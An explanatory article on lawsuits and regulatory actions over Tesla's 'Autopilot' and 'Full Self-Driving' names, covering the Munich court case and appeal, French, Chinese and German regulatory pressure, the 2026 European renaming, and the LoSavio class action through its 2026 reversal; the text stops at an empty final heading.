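# Legal disputes over Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" names outside the California DMV case

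## What did Tesla sell under these names, and when does a name mislead in law?

Tesla sells software that steers, brakes and accelerates its cars while a human driver watches the road. It has marketed the basic version as "Autopilot" since the mid-2010s and a more expensive, more capable version as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since 2016. Neither makes a car autonomous, and Tesla tells its customers so. Regulators, trade bodies, buyers and investors in several countries have still argued that the names, and the promises Tesla made alongside them, mislead people about what the cars can do. The disputes were still running in early December 2026. Two months earlier, Tesla had given up the FSD name in Europe, and a US appeals court had undone the main class action by buyers without deciding whether Tesla's claims were false.

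### The packages and what they cost

Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and maintains its speed and its distance from the car ahead, functions that many new cars now have. Tesla meant it mainly for highways. The company also sold two paid packages that added to Autopilot, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its ruling on the buyers' suit, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). Enhanced Autopilot added automatic parking, a "Summon" function that moves the car with nobody in the driver's seat, and "Navigate on Autopilot" for highway routes. FSD included those features and added recognition of stop signs and traffic signals and automatic steering on ordinary streets. Tesla offered Enhanced Autopilot separately until early 2019 and again from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024. At other times, customers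 who wanted its features had to buy FSD.

Thomas LoSavio, the plaintiff in that suit, paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and another $3,000 for FSD in early 2017. Driving on ordinary streets came much later. In October 2020 Tesla released a test version, FSD Beta, to selected owners only, according to *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of its users. The price of FSD had reached $10,000 by early 2021, according to Teslarati's *Tesla says its Full Self-Driving subscription is coming*, and that July Tesla added a subscription at $199 a month. The purchase price peaked at $15,000 in September 2022, and Tesla cut it to $12,000 in 2023 and $8,000 in 2024. Since mid-February 2026 Tesla has sold FSD in the United States only by subscription, at $99 a month, according to Electrek (2026).

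### Why all of it is Level 2

Engineers classify driving systems on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, developed by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car handles steering and speed together, but the driver must stay in control throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving and monitors the road, but the human must stand by to take over. Level 4 needs no driver input within set places or conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) classes Autopilot as Level 2, along with GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of 17 FSD users, also classes FSD as Level 2.

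Software that turns left at junctions and software that merely holds a lane can both be Level 2, because the line between Level 2 and the levels above it depends on who has to watch the road, not on how many features the system has. Tesla advertises on its current product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the system can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. It states a few lines later that the system does not replace the driver, which keeps FSD at Level 2.

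In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, finds a broad consensus among developers and regulators that "self-driving" refers only to systems whose user need not pay attention. He finds that Tesla uses the term this way too. On that reading, Tesla has given a Level 2 product a name that belongs to a higher level of automation.

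### How the names changed

On 19 October 2016 Tesla published a post headed "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware", which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduced the same day. That hardware claim later became the core of the buyers' suit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged website advertising, which it dated from May 2021, that used the label "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also reports that the agency filed accusations in November 2023 and that Tesla afterwards dropped "Capability" and began to write "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* noted that "(Supervised)" replaced "(Beta)" for drivers who had been using the test version.

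Tesla then stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, Electrek reported. Electrek noted that the change steered owners towards FSD, which they have to pay for. Tesla's US website still used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the European sites had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 9 October.

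### Three legal tests

Whether a name is legally misleading depends a good deal on who is suing and for what. Three bodies of law are relevant, and they differ in what the accuser must prove.

| | Unfair competition | Buyers' fraud suits | Wire or securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Would an average consumer come away with a false impression? | Would the claim deceive a reasonable buyer on a point that mattered, and did it cost money? | Did someone state a material falsehood, intending to deceive? |
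| Seller's state of mind | Usually irrelevant | Irrelevant under some consumer statutes; central to common-law fraud | Decisive |
| Typical outcome | An order to stop the advertising | Refunds or damages | Criminal punishment, civil penalties or damages to investors |

The left-hand column describes the kind of law that European courts apply to advertising, usually in cases brought by a rival firm or an association. These cases don't require anyone to have bought a car. The labels can be confusing because American buyers use California's Unfair Competition Law to get money back, so their suits belong in the middle column.

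The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the requirements for that middle column. Under the California consumer statutes, a plaintiff has to show a misrepresentation that a reasonable person would think important when deciding whether to buy. Common-law fraud requires more, because the statement must be false and the seller must have known it. Negligent misrepresentation falls between the two, since a seller can be liable for asserting something false without reasonable grounds. The usual measure of the loss is the price paid minus the value of what the buyer received. LoSavio's side put that value at zero and so asked for all the FSD money back, which Tesla disputes.

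Wire fraud and securities fraud, in the right-hand column, depend on the speaker's state of mind. To prove wire fraud, a prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that the accused meant to cheat people out of money. In securities cases, the falsehood must matter to investors, who may care about different things than car buyers do, and recklessness can be enough in civil cases. An executive who sincerely predicts something that then fails to happen has not committed either kind of fraud.

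Suppose a Tesla sales page includes the sentence "this car has Full Self-Driving". The sentence is true in the sense that the car has the package of that name. A judge in an unfair-competition case would still find it misleading if ordinary readers take it to mean that the car drives itself. A buyer who sued over the same sentence might recover nothing if she had read the supervision notice before ordering, or if the features she got were worth what she paid. A prosecutor would have the hardest task of the three, because there was no intent to deceive if the employee who wrote the sentence honestly believed that readers would take it as a product label, even if many people misread it.

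### How drivers read the names

What an average consumer understands by a name is a question of fact. The best-known study of how drivers understand these names comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, but its fieldwork is now old, dating from 2018. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two names picked at random from those of five Level 2 systems, without telling them the make of car or anything else about the system. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. Those included Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking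 their hands off the wheel. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

Respondents knew only the name, so the design isolates its effect well. It also leaves out everything a real customer would see before buying, and it did not cover "Full Self-Driving."

A newer British survey fills that last gap. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, which the polling firm Ipsos conducted for the UK Department for Transport in March 2025. One question was how much attention a driver needs to pay when each named feature is on. The right answer for all five names below is full attention.

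| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Adding "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" reduced the share of respondents who thought the car needed no attention from 12% to 4%. Most of those people seem to have moved only one step, to believing that a driver must be ready to take over in some situations, which is closer to Level 3 than to Level 2. The total share giving a wrong answer stayed at 44%. The word had a larger effect on beliefs about specific behaviour: 32% thought a driver could take their hands off the wheel with "Full Self-Driving" on, compared with 22% for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Autopilot had the highest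 share, at 35%.

Many respondents didn't know what Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise were, so the raw figures exaggerate the gap between those names and Tesla's. Among people who gave an answer, about 57% got "Full Self-Driving" wrong and about 55% got Autopilot wrong, against roughly 49% for BlueCruise and 47% for Super Cruise. Tesla's names still did worse, but people evidently misunderstand driver assistance under other names too. An IIHS survey of people who use these systems supports this. Gizmodo's *42% of Tesla Autopilot Users Say They Feel 'Comfortable' Treating Their Vehicles* reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users, even though the name Super Cruise doesn't suggest self-driving.

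Other recent polls are less direct evidence. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed more than 8,000 US consumers in 2025, and 78% wanted rules requiring Tesla's advertisements to show the proper use of Autopilot and FSD, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025). That measures support for regulation, which people who understand the names could also favor. The average consumer's understanding is also changing. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 58% of 2,898 American vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. A judge deciding how people read an advertisement in 2017 should therefore probably not rely on how they read one now.

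*Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reported that Tesla released its own online survey of 675 German owners in November 2016, after German regulators had called the Autopilot name misleading. Tesla said that 98% of them understood what the feature could and could not do. But owners have had the chance to learn from the car, and an advertisement also has to be clear to people who have not bought one. Familiarity with self-driving cars does not reliably prevent misunderstanding either. In the British survey, 59% of those who claimed to know a great deal about self-driving cars were wrong about "Full Self-Driving", compared with 25% of those who had never heard of such cars. Some of that gap may only reflect that confident people are more willing to give an answer.

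### Tesla's defence and the California finding

Tesla consistently replies that it tells drivers at every stage to stay attentive. The owner's manual describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". Before first using FSD, a driver must click through a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Offers FSD Subscription For $199 To Eligible Owners* (2021) quotes Tesla's message to eligible owners when the subscription began that year, which stated that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. Tesla has a fair point, because anyone who read these notices and still believed that the car needed no driver was ignoring clear warnings.

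Warnings are a weaker defence against some claims than others. A manual or a pop-up reaches the customer after the sale, so it does little to correct an advertisement, while a notice on the order page comes in time. A warning may also address a different belief from the one the buyer complains about. In the buyers' suit, Tesla argued that its manuals and contracts had made the need for a driver "crystal clear". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that those documents concerned what the cars could do at the time, whereas LoSavio complained about what Tesla had said the same hardware would make possible later. A buyer could accept every warning about the current software and still have paid for the capabilities Tesla said would come later. The court wrote this in its August 2025 ruling on whether the case could go forward as a class action. The appeals court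 has since undone that ruling.

The California DMV's case is a useful comparison because it concerned advertising, not refunds to buyers. On 16 December 2025, the agency adopted an administrative law judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla avoided the suspension by removing "Autopilot" from its California marketing, as the agency announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The company continued to sell "Full Self-Driving" with the word "Supervised" after the name.

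## Which courts and regulators outside the United States have objected?

A Munich court ruled against Tesla over the name "Autopilot" more than five years before California's regulator reached a similar finding. Tesla appealed and won back almost everything it had lost. It made a larger concession on names in October 2026, after pressure from a transport ministry and while it needed permission to sell its software across Europe.

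### The Munich judgment of 2020

The plaintiff was the Wettbewerbszentrale, a private association that German businesses fund to police unfair competition. It works largely by sending warning letters, and sent 3,474 in 2017. On 30 July 2019 it sent one to Tesla's German subsidiary about the Model 3's online order page. Tesla rejected the complaint a month later, and the association sued in October.

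Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) ruled for the association on 14 July 2020, in case 33 O 14041/19. Some reports named the wrong court, including DW's *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts*, which attributed the ruling to the "higher state court". That court became involved only on appeal.

The official text, LG München I's *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), gives two grounds for the ruling. The order page gave an average consumer the impression that the car could drive without human intervention, although both sides agreed that it was a Level 2 system. The page also suggested that such driving was legal in Germany. German traffic law at the time allowed some automated driving with a driver on board, but it had no rules for cars without one. The association did not have to prove that any customer had been deceived, because German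 unfair-competition law requires only a sufficient danger of deception.

The court examined the whole block of text and then five parts of it separately.

| Wording on the order page (translated) | False impression or promise the court found |
|---|---|
| The whole block, from "Autopilot included" to the list of coming features | The car can drive itself completely, and may legally do so in Germany |
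| "Autopilot" | The car can drive fully autonomously |
| "Full potential for autonomous driving" | The car can do so already or after a minor upgrade, or only regulation stands in the way |
| "Navigate with Autopilot functionality", described as automatic motorway driving from entry to exit | The driver can attend to other things on any motorway |
| "Summon", by which a parked car comes to its owner | Driverless retrieval is legal in Germany |
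| "By the end of the year: […] automatic driving in town" | The feature will, with reasonable certainty, arrive by the end of 2019 |

The promise in the last row was the easiest to check, since the parties agreed that the feature did not exist at the end of 2019. The Summon finding is more debatable. Tesla told the court that the Dutch vehicle authority had approved the function and that the approval was valid throughout the EU. The judges replied that, regardless of any approval, a car moving with nobody inside counted as autonomous driving, which German law did not yet cover.

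### The argument over aviation

Tesla has given different accounts of what the word "Autopilot" brings to mind. In October 2016, it defended the name by saying that in aerospace the word had for decades meant a support system under a human pilot's direct supervision (Electrek, 2016). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter after the 2020 judgment that the name came from aviation. In the Munich courtroom, however, Tesla argued that car buyers draw no parallel with aviation and that in a car the word is a general label for driver assistance.

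The judges thought that the comparison with an aircraft's autopilot was unavoidable and counted against Tesla. In their view, the public believes that an aircraft's autopilot does all the steering for parts of a flight. They found support in a Wikipedia extract that Tesla itself had filed, which stated that the pilot can then concentrate on other tasks.

That reasoning is incomplete because an aircraft on autopilot still has a pilot on board. The comparison therefore suggests a car whose driver can look away for a while, which is closer to Level 3 than to a car that needs no driver. This probably doesn't help Tesla's argument, though, because a driver who believed either thing about a Level 2 car would be wrong.

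Tesla also submitted a survey in which 98% of participants said that "Autopilot" did not make them think of a fully autonomous car. The court gave it no weight because all the participants already drove Teslas. The judges relied instead on their own understanding of the word, reasoning that they were potential car buyers themselves. Korosec reported the same percentage from a survey of Tesla owners in 2016, though that may not be the survey Tesla submitted.

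The rest of Tesla's defence was hard to reconcile. The company argued that nobody would take the order page to be offering a fully autonomous car, but it also told the court that its cars could already, in principle, drive entirely on their own using their cameras, sensors and computer. A defendant may argue in the alternative, but the second claim made it harder to present "full potential for autonomous driving" as a modest phrase.

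### Why the notice on the order page failed

At the bottom of the page, Tesla stated that the "currently activated functions" required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The parties disagreed about whether a customer had to scroll to see this notice. The court saw no need to decide that point, because it found the notice unclear even for someone who read it. The notice did not identify which functions were currently active. It also mentioned "autonomy functions" that would need billions of kilometres of driving as proof, and a reader could not tell whether any of these were already active in the car.

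The judges also objected to the German wording of Tesla's notice, which warned that legal approval might take longer "je nach Rechtsprechung" ("depending on case law"). This looks like a mistranslation of the English "jurisdiction". The judges read it literally, as implying that German courts grant approvals for autonomous driving, which they do not.

The court set a high standard for clarity because cars are expensive and misunderstandings about them can be dangerous. It accepted that customers would see more warnings before their first drive, but those in the manual and on the car's screen came after the purchase. Nothing on the order page directed customers to the explanations elsewhere on Tesla's website.

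### What the court actually banned

The court barred Tesla from advertising a car's features with any of the listed wordings in the way shown in a screenshot of the Model 3 order page. The list included the single word "Autopilot", so headlines about a ban on the name had some basis, but Tesla did not have to rename the product, change the software or stop selling it. Spirit Legal's *Palo Alto, we have a problem*, a law firm's commentary on the case, reported that Tesla could no longer use the term for its driver-assistance system, a broader ban than the court ordered.

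For each breach, Tesla risked a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for one of its managing directors. It also had to pay the association €299.60 towards the cost of the warning letter.

To enforce the order before any appeal was over, the Wettbewerbszentrale would have had to put up €100,000 as security. Electrive's *German court deems Tesla Autopilot ads misleading* (2020) also reported this condition. Tesla appealed, and the German trade paper Automobilwoche reported that it kept using the name in the meantime, which suggests the association chose not to take the financial risk.

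### How Tesla won the appeal

The Munich Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht München) ruled largely in Tesla's favour in October 2021. The Wettbewerbszentrale then asked the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, for permission to appeal. That court refused on 28 July 2022, as Euronews' *German court lets Tesla ads continue referring to autonomous driving* (2022) reported, which left Tesla free to advertise with both "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving". The refusal made the 2021 ruling final, but because the Federal Court of Justice did not hear the case, it has never ruled on whether the name misleads.

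The public learned of the higher court's reasoning mainly through Teslamag, a German trade site. According to Basic Thinking (2022), which relayed Teslamag's account, the judges found that the intended audience of Tesla's website understood that its cars "can neither drive autonomously nor are allowed to" in Germany. They accepted Tesla's argument that the context of the page made this clear.

The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about how readers understood the page. Representative evidence from the public might have helped, but Tesla's survey covered only its own drivers. The 2025 British survey found people split over how much attention Autopilot needs, evenly enough that two reasonable courts could reach opposite conclusions. It is only a rough guide here because it took place six years later in another country. Its respondents also did not see the order page, while the higher court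 was judging how website visitors understood the word in context.

Tesla did lose on one point. electrive's *Autopilot doesn't keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022) reported that the company would have to be more careful in how it described future features. CleanTechnica's *German Court Overrules "Tesla Autopilot" Marketing Ban* (2022) identified the problem as the promise that more features would arrive "by the end of the year", and added that Tesla had already switched to "in the near future". The loss had little practical effect because the offending lines were already gone from Tesla's website. The name survived, but the dated promise was easier to reject because a court can check a date without judging how readers understand it, as it must with "Autopilot".

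### Germany's request in 2016

German officials objected to the name before the Wettbewerbszentrale did. In October 2016 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, asked Tesla to stop advertising its cars as having an Autopilot. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) made the request in a letter that called the term misleading, Fortune (2016) reported. The KBA also wrote to Tesla owners to say that the cars required their constant attention.

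Tesla apparently refused. The European Transport Safety Council's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) noted that the company's German website still used the term in early November. A Tesla spokeswoman pointed to the company's warnings to drivers.

The KBA was in a weak position because Tesla had obtained its European approval for Autopilot in the Netherlands. That July the authority had said that it would not itself have approved software still in a "beta" phase, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Musk counters Federal Motor Transport Authority* (2016). Musk answered that Tesla used the word "beta" so that drivers would not get too comfortable. His answer is somewhat at odds with Tesla's denial that the name "Autopilot" made drivers careless.

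### France and China in 2025

In June 2025, France's consumer-protection authority, the DGCCRF, ordered Tesla's French subsidiary to stop several commercial practices it considered deceptive, including claims that the cars could drive fully autonomously. The agency did not have to win a lawsuit first. It gave the company four months to comply, with a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay on the autonomous-driving claims. The penalty made delay expensive for Tesla, which had been able to keep advertising in Germany while its appeal was pending.

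In March 2025, Tesla dropped "FSD" from the Chinese name of its software and called it "Intelligent Assisted Driving". In April, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told all carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" when they advertised driver assistance. The April instruction cannot by itself explain Tesla's earlier change, although the company may have seen it coming. Because the instruction bans particular words, officials do not have to show how customers understood any one advertisement, which was the question that divided the Munich courts.

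### The European renaming of 2026

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator approved a more restricted version of FSD (Supervised) than the American one. According to Claims Journal, the regulator said in its statement that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", which contradicts the plain meaning of the product's name. Tesla kept that name on its European websites for another six months.

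After the Dutch decision, Tesla still needed approval in Germany and other countries, though an EU vote could give it access across the Union. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, supported the technology but objected to its name. The transport ministry (BMV) page *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems* describes him as working for prompt approval throughout Europe. TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading 'Full Self Driving' name* reported that Germany had no problem with the system itself but wanted a different name to avoid misleading customers.

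In early October the ministry announced that the name would change. Tesla replaced "FSD (Supervised)" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European sites late on Thursday 8 October, according to Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*. At that point the change had appeared only on the websites, and nobody had confirmed a change to the cars' software. The system was still not approved in Germany. Schock wrote that the EU vote would take place in December at the earliest, so Tesla gave up the name about two months before the vote could happen, with no guarantee of the result.

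German coverage treated the renaming as a concession. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Assisted Driving»: Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um* (2026) described Tesla as giving way in its struggle for Europe-wide approval, and *Aus FSD wird Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reported that the company had met a demand of the federal government. ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026) noted that Tesla had now renamed the technology twice. The order of events fits this explanation well. Tesla also kept the old name in the United States, where it did not need the EU's permission. If it had simply found "Full Self-Driving" confusing, it would have had the same reason to drop the name there.

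### Why the ministry succeeded where the lawsuit failed

Tesla risked little by fighting the Munich case, because it kept selling cars and using the name during the appeal, and even a final defeat would have required it only to rewrite its advertising. In 2026, delay hurt Tesla because it could not offer the system to German drivers without approval, and a dispute over the name might have prolonged the wait. Bilger also did not have to prove what an average consumer believes, the question on which the Wettbewerbszentrale had lost.

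Germany also had more leverage over Tesla than in 2016. Tesla could ignore the KBA's letter then because it already had a Dutch approval valid in the rest of Europe, and it relied on such approvals again in its defence in Munich. EU type approvals for automated driving systems apply throughout the Union, as the Bundestag's research service notes, and Tesla wanted the same for its supervised system. A Dutch approval alone was not enough for that. Tesla also needed support in an EU vote, which Germany, as a large member state, could influence but not decide alone.

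Officials who control an approval do not always use that control to get a name changed. The Dutch regulator had at least as much control in April, when Tesla was asking it for the first European approval, but its decision left the old name in place. Bilger raised the issue of the name while Tesla was still waiting for an answer. California's DMV had put similar pressure on Tesla over its dealer licence.

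A drawback of the ministry's success, for anyone who hopes to challenge the name elsewhere, is that a minister's demand during an approval process creates no precedent. Tesla could also meet the demand without admitting that "Full Self-Driving" had ever misled anyone. The Munich judges, by contrast, had to publish their reasons, which Tesla could then challenge before a higher court. The final German ruling on Tesla's advertising is still the one that allowed "Autopilot".

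## Can buyers of Full Self-Driving get their money back?

The German disputes could change Tesla's advertising but could not get customers refunds. Buyers seeking refunds have to sue Tesla or take it to arbitration, and in the United States they have so far had more success individually than in groups. Their main joint effort is *LoSavio v. Tesla*, a California case that began in September 2022. More than four years later, no court has decided whether Tesla's claims at the centre of the case were false.

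### What Tesla told LoSavio

In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid a total of $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD on his new Model S. His suit rests on two statements about what the car would do later, which the trial court in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* called the Hardware Statement and the Cross-Country Statement.

At a press conference on 19 October 2016, Musk said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5, or driverless, operation (the "Hardware Statement"). Tesla repeated the claim on its website and added that the cars would be substantially safer than a human driver. LoSavio says he read the claim on the website that month and again in a Tesla newsletter in November.

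Also that October, Musk said that by the end of 2017 Tesla would demonstrate a drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York with nobody touching the controls (the "Cross-Country Statement"). LoSavio took this to mean that the software would reach his car within a year or two. Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to provide this capability.

### How arbitration shrank the case

Several other owners sued at the same time, but Tesla's order agreement contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. On 30 September 2023, Haywood Gilliam, the judge then in charge, sent four of the five plaintiffs to arbitration. The clause, quoted in Gilliam (2023), *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al*, let buyers opt out by letter within 30 days of signing. According to Tesla's records, only LoSavio had done so.

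The four owners argued that Tesla had not given them fair notice of its arbitration terms, which were in the order agreement. Gilliam disagreed, because a line directly above the "Place Order" button stated that the buyer accepted the agreement and linked to it in blue. The Hardware Statement was on a page that buyers could skip, which later helped Tesla on appeal.

Gilliam also dismissed LoSavio's claims but let him rewrite them. Judge Rita Lin, who took over the case, ruled on a revised version on 15 May 2024. She dismissed every warranty claim. She let LoSavio continue with his claims of fraud, negligence and breach of California's consumer statutes, but only to the extent that they relied on the Hardware Statement or the Cross-Country Statement.

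### The classes Lin certified

One person can sue on behalf of a group only if a judge certifies the group as a class. Because LoSavio wanted money for the class members, he had to show that questions with the same answer for every buyer outweighed questions whose answers varied. The most contested question was whether the whole class had been exposed to the claim at issue. If a seller made the same important false claim to a whole class, California law lets a court infer that the members relied on it. Otherwise, each buyer has to show that they saw the claim.

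Lin certified three classes on 18 August 2025. All were limited to people who had paid for FSD and either now lived in California or had bought or leased the car there.

| Class | Members | When they paid for FSD | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Arbitration | Buyers from before the arbitration period | 20 October 2016 to 19 May 2017 | 3,595 |
| Arbitration Opt-Out | Buyers who opted out of arbitration | 19 May 2017 to 31 July 2024 | 212 |
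| Injunctive relief | Members of either class above who would like to buy FSD in future but cannot trust its advertising | As above | Not stated |

Lin left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot. Tesla had not marketed that package as full self-driving, so LoSavio had not shown that the hardware claim would matter to someone buying it.

The classes were small because few people had opted out of arbitration. If everyone counted in the larger class got back the $3,000 that LoSavio paid for FSD, Tesla would owe about $11 million, before interest or any punitive damages. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) put the company's market value at $1.40 trillion. A verdict that the hardware claim was false would probably have worried Tesla more than the refunds, since buyers elsewhere could have cited it.

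### Why only the Hardware Statement qualified

Courts generally accept that a whole class of buyers was exposed to a claim when it appears on the product's label, or in an advertising campaign so large that almost every buyer must have seen it. Tesla had no such label or campaign, ran no television or magazine advertisements, and sold its cars only through its own website and sales centres.

Lin thought this way of selling helped LoSavio. The Autopilot page of Tesla's website displayed the Hardware Statement from October 2016 to August 2024, and that page was typically Tesla's only detailed written description of the packages. She inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on FSD would have read it first. She conceded that the same evidence might not be enough against a traditional carmaker.

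Tesla answered with web traffic figures from December 2019, when more than 11 million people visited its site and only about 14,000 of them opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors were presumably not there to buy FSD, so the figures were little evidence of what buyers did. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that buyers read the page. Tesla's table also began in January 2017 and had no figures for the Autopilot page until late that year. By then the larger class, with about 94% of the people Lin counted, had finished buying, so neither side had traffic data for the Autopilot page from the period when that class was buying.

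The Cross-Country Statement failed because LoSavio could not show how widely it had spread. Musk had made it four times, three of those times on Twitter. His account had more than 200 million followers, but his 2017 post drew only about 300 engagements and his 2019 post about 2,300. LoSavio had no evidence that the claim had ever been on Tesla's website. He pointed to a video there in which the narrator said that the person in the driver's seat was present only for legal reasons, but the video did not mention a cross-country drive.

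Tesla's only permanent loss in the Munich case was over a promise that included a date. The comparable promise in California would also have been the easier one to prove false, but it dropped out of the class action before anyone had to do so.

### The reversal of October 2026

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed to hear Tesla's appeal before any trial. Lin paused the case on 5 January 2026, according to Mealey's *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026). The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that a court may not certify a class if substantial numbers of its members never saw the disputed statement.

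On 16 October 2026 Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress reversed the certification of all three classes. They found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A customer could order FSD without opening the Autopilot page, whereas a label reaches everyone who buys the product.

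In her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin wrote in a footnote that the other channels were not enough to show classwide exposure when the Hardware Statement was absent from Tesla's site. She therefore ended the class period in July 2024, just before Tesla took the statement down. By that reasoning, once the appeal judges rejected her inference about the website, the newsletter, the blog post and Musk's remarks were not enough to support the class.

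### An invented case with 100 buyers

Suppose 100 people each paid $5,000 for FSD, and 70 of them read the Autopilot page before ordering. The other 30 never opened it because they decided on a test drive or took a friend's advice.

If Tesla had printed the hardware claim on a label in every car, a jury could decide once, for all 100 buyers, whether it was false and whether it would matter to a reasonable buyer. If the claim was on a web page, the jury could still decide those two points once, but someone would also have to work out which 70 buyers had read it. Few buyers can prove what they read online years ago, and Tesla would want to question each of them. The trial would become 100 short hearings, which a class action is meant to avoid. Without those hearings, Tesla would have to pay $150,000 to 30 people who could not have been misled by the page because they hadn't read it.

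If 98 of the 100 had read the page, the class might well have survived, since courts require only that almost every member saw the claim. The dispute in *LoSavio* is therefore about what proportion of the class saw it, which nobody had measured. LoSavio's marketing expert had not yet surveyed consumers. A survey of FSD buyers might have helped, although their memories of a web page from early 2017 would be unreliable by now.

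### The request for a rehearing

The plaintiffs' lawyers said the judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here", including how important the hardware claim was to Tesla's marketing. They then asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying deceptive-advertising classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The request appears to have been undecided in early December 2026, but the evidence is weak because the U.S. Chamber's online record of the case lists nothing after the October ruling, not even the request.

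Full-court rehearings are rare. The court also has less reason to grant one here because the October ruling is unpublished and so does not bind judges in other cases.

The lawsuit can continue whatever happens to the request. LoSavio can pursue his own claim before Lin, and Ehsan notes that the plaintiffs could propose a narrower class of buyers who can show they saw the statement. The mailing list for the November 2016 newsletter might help identify some of them, if Tesla still has it. Tesla would no doubt reply that receiving the email doesn't prove a buyer read it.

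### Could the product's name have carried the case?

Everyone in Lin's classes had paid for a package called Full Self-Driving. A claim based on that name would largely avoid the exposure problem, because nobody could order the package without seeing its name.

Another group of lawyers is now trying something similar. In June 2026, David Waller sued Tesla in the same federal court on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people whose cars had Hardware 1, 2, 2.5 or 3, successive versions of Tesla's sensors and computer. His *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that "Autopilot", "Enhanced Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" are deceptive names for driver assistance.

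Suing over the name "Full Self-Driving" would be harder because the name makes a vaguer claim than the Hardware Statement did. Engineers can test whether a 2017 car has the equipment to drive itself, but the name doesn't specify when the car will do so or with which computer. Tesla's warnings would also be a stronger defense. In Lin's view they did not contradict the Hardware Statement, but they do contradict a buyer who says the name made her think the car already drove itself.

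She could answer that the name promised a future ability, and the word "Capability" offers some support for that reading. But to show what Tesla had promised, she would probably turn to the website and Musk's speeches, and Tesla could again ask which buyers had seen them. A class action based on the name would probably be easier to certify than LoSavio's but harder to win at trial.

Waller faces other obstacles. Most buyers since May 2017 have accepted the arbitration clause. Tesla has also changed the product's name over the years, so his class may need different cut-off dates for different names. Owners of Hardware 1 cannot rely on the October 2016 claim, because Musk was describing the next generation of hardware.

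### Was the hardware good enough?

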